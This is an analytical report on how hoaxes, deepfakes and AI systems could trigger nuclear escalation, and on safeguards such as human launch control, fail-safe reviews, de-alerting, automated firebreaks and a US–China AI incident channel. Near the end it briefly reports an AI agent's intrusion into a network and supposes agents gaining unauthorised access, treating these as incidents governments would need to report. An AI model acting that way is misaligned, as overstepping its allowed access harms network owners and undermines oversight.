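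On 15 May the IAEA said that, based on the information available to it, no nuclear facility in Pakistan had leaked or released radiation (The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan IAEA* (2025)). That information is limited because IAEA inspectors do not visit Pakistan's weapon stores. But the Stimson Center also found hardly any evidence of a strike beyond the false leak reports and ambiguous videos, at least one of which came from another conflict.

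The memo appeared three days after the ceasefire, so it cannot have affected the fighting. If it had appeared on the night of 9 May, Pakistani officers could have checked the site themselves. The Indian government could not have inspected the hills, and it might have wondered how Pakistan would respond if it believed the story.

Pakistani commanders had a stronger reason to worry about their nuclear forces. The Strategic Plans Division, which plans for Pakistan's nuclear weapons, has its offices little more than a kilometre from the Nur Khan base, in the same military district. Indian media reported that Indian intelligence had intercepted Pakistani messages about fears of further strikes on command centres. If those reports are accurate, the fear came from a real attack.

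### Conflicting reports about the nuclear command body

On the morning of 10 May, Pakistan's military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, the body that oversees the country's nuclear weapons. Khawaja Asif, the minister who answered the fabricated article in 2016, then told a television channel that no such meeting had happened or was scheduled, according to Malay Mail's *Pakistan's defence minister rejects claims of nuclear discussions after military operation* (2025). He called the nuclear option "a very distant possibility" (The Sun (Malaysia)).

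Both statements may have been honest. Yusuf and Zeb write that the prime minister called the meeting and then cancelled it while American diplomacy was at its most intense. People who heard only the first announcement could have thought Pakistan was considering nuclear use, and those who heard both would not have known which to believe. A fact-checker could not have helped, because the sources were authentic.

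The Stimson Center shows that Washington was alarmed before the last night's fighting, which some accounts suggest was the cause. Vice President J. D. Vance telephoned India's prime minister at about 9 p.m. Pakistani time on 9 May because of what CNN's sources called "alarming intelligence". The call came hours before the announcement about the command authority, so the announcement cannot have prompted it. The intelligence remains secret, but the Stimson Center thinks it might have concerned preparations to fire conventional missiles or a change in the readiness of Pakistan's nuclear forces.

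That second possibility is the main reason to be cautious about the claim that nothing nuclear happened. Yusuf and Zeb found no public evidence that Pakistan took any step towards nuclear use in the five crises they studied, including those of 2008 and 2025. But Moeed Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser until 2022 and may be inclined to present its conduct as responsible. Both governments also keep such steps secret. Even if Pakistan raised its nuclear readiness on 9 May, no published evidence suggests that false information was the reason.

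### Two deepfakes from the war in Ukraine

On 16 March 2022, hackers put a fake video of President Volodymyr Zelensky on a Ukrainian television station's website. In it, he appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The picture was crude, and Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might release a video like it. Zelensky replied the same day with a video of his own. No unit is known to have surrendered because of the fake.

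The second deepfake was more closely connected to nuclear risk because it claimed that a nuclear-armed state had been invaded. On 5 June 2023 hackers broadcast a fake address by Vladimir Putin on radio and television stations in Russian regions near Ukraine. The fake Putin announced that Ukrainian troops had invaded, declared martial law in three border regions and ordered a general mobilisation. The Kremlin's spokesman said the same day that the broadcast was a hack. Nobody has publicly proved who was behind either deepfake.

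Both fakes imitated a leader to influence the public or ordinary soldiers, whereas the 2008 caller imitated a foreign minister to influence a president. A Russian general would not expect orders from a local radio station, but a president does expect calls from foreign ministers.

### AI, timing and trust

| False item | Who made it | Documented effect | Time to correction | Weakest part of the evidence |
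|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Zardari, 2008 | A jailed militant, according to unnamed investigators | Air force alert and armed patrols | About a day | The caller's identity; how much of the alert the call caused |
| Israeli threat, 2016 | Unknown writer for AWD News | Nuclear warning on Twitter | Under a day after the tweet | The writer's motive |
| Evacuation order, 2017 | Unknown | Alarm among families; an investigation | Quick official denial | Whether North Korea noticed |
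| Pakistani spokesman, 2025 | Unknown | False news stories | Under a day | What commanders saw |
| Radiation memo, 2025 | Unknown | Public rumour | Two days | Whether any official believed it |
| Zelensky, 2022 | Unproven | None known on the fighting | Same day | Who made it |
| Putin, 2023 | Unproven | None known on Russian forces | Same day | Who made it; how many believed it |

The only item in the table known to have prompted armed forces to act was a telephone call that, as far as anyone knows, involved no AI. The deepfakes were technically more sophisticated but had less effect. The call came while Pakistan was expecting an Indian attack, and the caller seemed to be someone with the authority to make the threat. Later in the same crisis, an ambiguous message from a real official had a similar effect. The American senator John McCain, visiting the region, seemed to tell Pakistani leaders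 that India intended to attack and that Washington could not prevent it. It was unclear whether his government had authorised the message. Pakistan responded by warning India, through the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, that it would retaliate at once.

AI could still be important despite this comparison, because nobody is known to have tried its most dangerous use during a nuclear crisis, a private call to a leader in the cloned voice of a rival. In June 2025 an impostor did something fairly similar, using AI to imitate Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in messages to three foreign ministers. Voice cloning would help most against staff who rely on recognising a voice. The comparison also rests on few cases, and governments have good reasons to hide that they were deceived. A suspect in the Zardari case emerged only after a year, and the cables that revealed India's mistaken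 confirmation became public only through a leak, so it is too early to judge the crises of 2026 in the same way.

The 2008 caller also tried to reach Condoleezza Rice, who feared a war too. He could presumably have told her the same story in the same voice, but American officials checked who was calling and did not put him through.

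## Which safeguards address which failure?

Most safeguards address only specific failures. Checking the caller's identity stopped a hoaxer from reaching Condoleezza Rice in 2008, but it would have been useless against the faulty chip of June 1980, whose false numbers came over the proper line from NORAD. A nuclear crisis could begin by accident with a wrong warning, a supervisor who trusts a machine too readily, automated forces that escalate on their own, false information from outside, or an accident that another state mistakes for an attack. Governments most often promise human control of the launch order, but this does little about the errors that have occurred.

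### What human control covers

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader pledge in 2022 to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" such a decision, including the steps used to inform a leader of what is happening. If Russia's disputed commitment counts, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised human control in some form, presumably all except Israel and North Korea.

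The United Nations General Assembly has also taken up the subject, though its resolutions do not bind states. In December 2024 it adopted a general resolution on military AI by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. Russia and North Korea voted no. A narrower resolution on AI in nuclear command received less support. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved it in November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and both the United States and Russia voted no.

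A year later, President Donald Trump and Xi apparently extended the idea to conventional war. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. China's foreign ministry said AI should stay under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Washington has not explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike.

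If states kept these promises, none of them would build an automatic launch system of the kind Schwartz and Horowitz described to British MPs. That benefit is worth having, and states would give up little beyond the threat such a system might add. But the promises would not have prevented any false alarm on record. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, people controlled the launch decision, and the errors were in the information they received from machines. A president who ordered a launch because of a false radar track would not break the 2024 promise.

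The 2022 wording comes closer to addressing the problem, but an officer who reads the president an unchecked AI summary would still count as "involved" in informing him. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* asks what human control means if leaders rely on AI assessments or need AI to keep up with fast-moving events. The question has become more pressing. In March 2026, the head of STRATCOM called AI and machine learning "now integral" to its mission of analysing large streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

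### A wrong warning

The best protection against a wrong warning is a second source of evidence that the same fault cannot affect. In the earlier example, a satellite system gives one false alarm about every 11 years, and a radar also reports an attack in one of every 1,000 of those false alarms. If officers confirm an attack only when both sensors report one, a confirmed false alarm would occur about once in 11,000 years. But if each sensor misses 1 percent of real attacks, officers would fail to confirm about 2 percent of them.

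That is a very good trade-off, but it depends on the two sensors making different mistakes. If shared software led the radar to repeat half of the satellite's false alarms, a confirmed false alarm would occur about every 23 years. Engineers could reduce this danger by training the satellite and radar programs separately and showing officers both results before any combined score. This would require a second development team and give officers more disagreements to resolve within minutes. American command posts already had separate routes to sensor data in 1979, which is how they discovered that NORAD's display was wrong. It is not publicly known whether any newer AI software preserves that separation.

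Engineers could also test new software on past false alarms, such as the simulated attack of November 1979 and the sunlit clouds of 1983, though they would have to reconstruct some of the data. Software that often made mistakes could still pass five such tests in a row by luck, so engineers would learn more by running thousands of simulated variants. They could vary the sun's position or the number of false missiles, or add a broken sensor. They would also need to include simulated attacks, since software that never raised an alarm would pass every false-alarm test. Even a perfect score would cover only the causes of error that someone had thought of. No nuclear-armed state has published results of this kind.

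A fail-safe review examines the whole system rather than testing its parts separately. The Nuclear Threat Initiative defines it as a comprehensive, independent and periodic review to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Before June 1980, a reviewer who asked what a single failed chip could do might have noticed that NORAD's filler messages looked like attack warnings.

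Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former US ambassador to the United Nations, led an American fail-safe review in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in its defence law for 2022. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that account for AI. It argues that earlier reviews could assume that systems behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test them adequately, but that these assumptions may no longer hold. Reviewers need access to some of a state's most secret systems, which limits who can do the work and what they can publish. Software may also change before a long review ends, so a review every decade or two would be too infrequent.

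Two rivals could also compare their warning data. At the end of 1999, when officials feared that the date change would confuse computers, Russian officers sat beside American ones at a temporary centre in Colorado and watched data from American warning systems. The two countries agreed in 2000 to open a permanent centre in Moscow but never did. A Russian officer there who saw a suspicious signal could have asked an American colleague whether American sensors showed a launch too. But Russia would have to believe the answer while it suspected an American attack. Each side would also reveal something about how well its sensors worked.

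### More time to find the error

All the false alarms in American and Soviet warning systems described here ended within about 35 minutes. If leaders had been forced to wait an hour before launching, they would have learned that the alarm was false, whatever had caused it. Delay is therefore the broadest safeguard against a wrong warning. It also protects against errors that nobody has thought to test for, and gives a supervisor who trusted a machine too readily time to reconsider.

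There are two ways to create that delay. A president can end launch on warning by ordering the armed forces to plan only for retaliation after an attack. This requires no new equipment, but rivals cannot verify it, and a later president could reverse it in a day. The other way is to lower alert levels by adding physical barriers to launch. Technicians could set a safety switch inside each silo that crews cannot release from their launch centre, or store warheads apart from missiles. These physical barriers would also make an unauthorised launch harder.

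States have lowered alert levels before. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered American bombers and 450 older ICBMs off alert without waiting for a treaty. Eight days later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced that he would take hundreds of Soviet missiles off alert. Both countries kept many other missiles ready to launch, as the United States and Russia still do.

The main objection to lowering alert levels is that forces that take longer to launch are easier to destroy. An enemy could attack missiles in their silos before technicians had made them ready. Lower alert levels could also cause a race to restore missiles in a crisis, since the side that finished first would have a temporary advantage, and each side would see the other's technicians at work. A false alarm that would once have ended in half an hour might start such a race.

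Supporters of lower alert levels reply that submarines can retaliate even if every silo is lost, so an enemy would have little reason to rush to attack the silos. An American missile submarine can carry 20 missiles with several warheads each, so one surviving boat could destroy dozens of targets. This argument is strong for the United States, as long as a president can still reach the submarines after an attack. It is weaker for Russia, which relies more on land-based missiles, and for Pakistan, which has no fleet of nuclear-powered missile submarines. Washington could therefore end launch on warning by itself at modest risk, but deep cuts in alert levels would probably require Russia to make similar cuts.

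Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wants nuclear-armed states to take concrete steps away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. Neither idea has made much progress. China is building a force that could launch on warning, and India may have begun fitting some warheads to missiles in peacetime.

An hour would not be enough for every failure. Pakistan and India needed about a day to sort out the hoax call of 2008. The call also helped cause an alert involving fighter jets, which lower nuclear alert levels would not have kept on the ground.

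### A supervisor who trusts the machine

Automation bias is hard to remove by telling people to be careful, so the most useful proposals test people and software together. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* would have five American defence and nuclear bodies write a standard procedure for doing so. It covers three kinds of test:

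1. Evaluators measure how often a model invents information, using data like those it would handle in service. Some of those data would be secret.
2. Operators use the system in conditions as close as possible to real ones, so that evaluators can see how far they defer to it.
3. A team attacks the system with known methods and records how both the software and its operators react.

STRATCOM and the Pentagon's digital and AI office would carry out the tests. The proposal would apply stricter oversight to early warning than to modelling how warheads age, for example, because there is less time to correct errors in a warning. It would also add the digital and AI office and the research agency DARPA to the Nuclear Weapons Council, which endorses military requirements and approves trade-offs between projects. Someone who understands AI could then object before the armed forces buy a system.

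The proposal is sensible but doesn't say how good a result must be, which is the hardest part. Suppose the standard were that trained officers accept fewer than 1 percent of false warnings. To show this with 95 percent confidence, evaluators would need about 300 trials with false warnings and no mistakes, for example 15 trials for each of 20 officers. But an officer who had just seen 15 false warnings would be unusually suspicious of the next one, so evaluators would have to hide the false warnings among many routine shifts, which would take far longer.

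Under the framework, which is still a proposal, STRATCOM would also test tools that its own commanders want to use. Independent fail-safe reviewers could check its results, so the two measures would work better together.

Operators could also write down their own reading of the sensor data before they see the software's score, as the volunteers did in the aircraft experiments. This would leave a record of whether the score changed their minds. It would take some of the three minutes that American warning teams have, so it might be better suited to the slower intelligence work that shapes what those teams expect.

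### Machine responses that run away

Keeping nuclear weapons under human control would not prevent a flash war between conventional forces, and such a war could damage a warning radar before any leader heard about it. Kimball suggests that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks" in command systems to block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation.

He does not give a design, but such a stop could work in at least two ways. The software could refuse to attack certain targets, such as early-warning radars and command posts that also serve nuclear forces, until a senior officer approved each one. Or it could limit how much force a system may use before a person must renew its permission. This limit would help even if only one side adopted it.

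A list of protected targets is harder to draw up, because a state may not know which enemy command posts have a nuclear role, and the enemy has a reason to keep this secret. If the enemy learned what was on the list, it could also put ordinary forces next to protected sites. India and Pakistan offer a partial precedent. They have promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, even in years of severe tension. Those lists cover civilian and fuel facilities such as reactors, and exchanging the locations of command posts would take much more trust.

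Armed forces would also have to test automatic stops with the crews who use them. Patriot units adopted one such stop in 2003, a launcher standby, but it failed because an officer overlooked that the batteries were in automatic mode. No nuclear-armed state is known to have agreed to such stops with a rival.

### False information from outside

A rule that staff must verify outside information before any change of alert would make it harder for a forged image or a cloned voice to set off a cycle of real alerts. Such a rule might require the following:

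1. Staff record where the item first appeared and whether other reports depend on it.
2. They compare it with something the forger could not have controlled, such as a new satellite picture of the same base.
3. They call the supposed speaker back on a number they already have.
4. They tell the leader which of these checks they have completed.
5. Until the checks are complete, the government takes only precautions that a rival could not mistake for preparations to attack, such as calling in staff.

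In 2008, Pakistani officials skipped a procedure similar to the third step, so a better rule would require a second official to approve any exception. Calling back can also go wrong. In the same case, India's attempt to check a hoax call apparently made the threat look authentic. The person calling back should therefore say which earlier call they are checking.

Technology can help with the first step. Some cameras and editing programs attach a digital signature to a file, which shows who signed it and whether anyone has changed it since. A signature cannot show that a caption is true or that a photographed exercise is harmless. A missing signature means little, because most genuine images don't have one and a forger can remove one. Software that detects fakes has the same limits as any other classifier, so its result alone should never be enough to raise or cancel an alert.

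Verification takes time, and if the threat is real, forces remain exposed while staff check. A government that can absorb an attack and still retaliate can accept this risk more easily, so slower nuclear forces and better media checks support each other. Intelligence agencies routinely compare sources, but no nuclear-armed state is known to have published a rule that ties changes in alert level to these checks.

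### An accident mistaken for an attack

Governments have the most experience with safeguards against this failure. Messages between Washington and Moscow took hours during the Cuban missile crisis, so the two governments set up a direct link in 1963. It carried text instead of speech to reduce the chance of misunderstanding. In 1971 they promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised event that could lead to a nuclear weapon detonating. They also promised to report unidentified objects on their warning systems, and signs of interference with those systems, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. That last provision would cover many of the AI-related incidents specialists now worry about, but it applies only to the United States and Russia.

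A hotline works only if the other side answers and believes the message. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Indian and Pakistani military commanders, by contrast, used their hotline to arrange the ceasefire of May 2025.

Launch notification tells a state about a missile test before its sensors detect it. Since 1988 Washington and Moscow have given each other at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and target area of long-range ballistic missile tests. Russia said in 2023 that it would continue to do so despite suspending New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, which has since expired. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give three days' notice of ballistic missile tests, but this did not cover cruise missiles like the one that India fired by mistake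 in 2022. The United States and China have no comparable agreement, although China gave notice of its Pacific test in 2024. Notification takes little effort, but the notice has to reach the radar crew, and Norway's notice of a rocket launch in 1995 did not reach Russia's.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House describing it as a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's term "super intelligence", and China describing it as one for "AI incidents". Neither account defines an incident. By mid-November neither government had published who would staff the channel, which events they would report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent said each government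 should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models.

On that description, the channel would cover an American company's agent that broke into a Chinese network. It is less clear whether it would cover a false missile warning from military software, which a government would be very reluctant to disclose. Specialists who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* focused on different events. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge expected reports of agents that gained unauthorised access, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

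Triolo also thought that both governments would first have to make companies report serious incidents at home. OpenAI took 54 days to record its agent's intrusion in Australia, and no hotline could have carried the news sooner. The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, expected the two sides to discuss the right questions: which incidents to report, how quickly, what to share and what to do if one side failed to report. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by Christopher LaRoche, who thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction but finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack was not under way.

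The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and a Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it, and both sides confirmed 27 November as the date of the next round, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the week before that date, and Trump then announced "joint guardrails" on AI without giving details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). No public account shows that the November round took place or that the channel is operating. Trade and finance officials can start such a channel, but in a crisis it would need to reach the officers who assess warnings.

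Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xi also called for open channels and early consultation to reduce miscalculation, Daily Pakistan's *Xi unites Trump, Putin on Nuclear Risk Talks at Shenzhen Summit* reports. A launch-notification agreement between Washington and Beijing would be a practical first step, because neither side would have to give up a weapon.

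### The measures compared

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Main cost or weakness | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of any launch | Automatic launch | Leaves errors in warnings and advice | Promised by up to seven states |
| Independent sensor paths | Wrong warning | Duplicate software; slightly more missed attacks | In force in the United States; unknown for newer AI |
| Tests on past false alarms | Wrong warning | Cover only causes someone has thought of | Proposed |
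| Fail-safe reviews | Wrong warning; trusting supervisor | Slow and secret | In use in the United States; proposed for all nuclear-armed states |
| Shared US–Russian warning centre | Wrong warning | Reveals what sensors can do | Promised in 2000, never opened |
| End of launch on warning | Wrong warning; trusting supervisor | Rivals cannot verify it | Proposed |
| Lower alert levels | Wrong warning; trusting supervisor; unauthorised launch | Possible race to restore readiness | Partly in force since 1991; further steps proposed |
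| Risk-assessment framework | Trusting supervisor | No standard for passing | Proposed |
| Automatic stops | Runaway machine responses | Needs knowledge of enemy sites | Proposed |
| Media checks before a change of alert | False information from outside | Delay; staff may skip them | Proposed as a formal rule |
| Hotlines | Accident mistaken for an attack; false information | The other side must answer and believe | In force |
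| Launch notification | Missile test mistaken for an attack | Gaps for cruise missiles and between the United States and China | In force between the United States and Russia |
| US–China AI incident channel | AI accident mistaken for an attack | No public definition, staff or deadlines | Promised |
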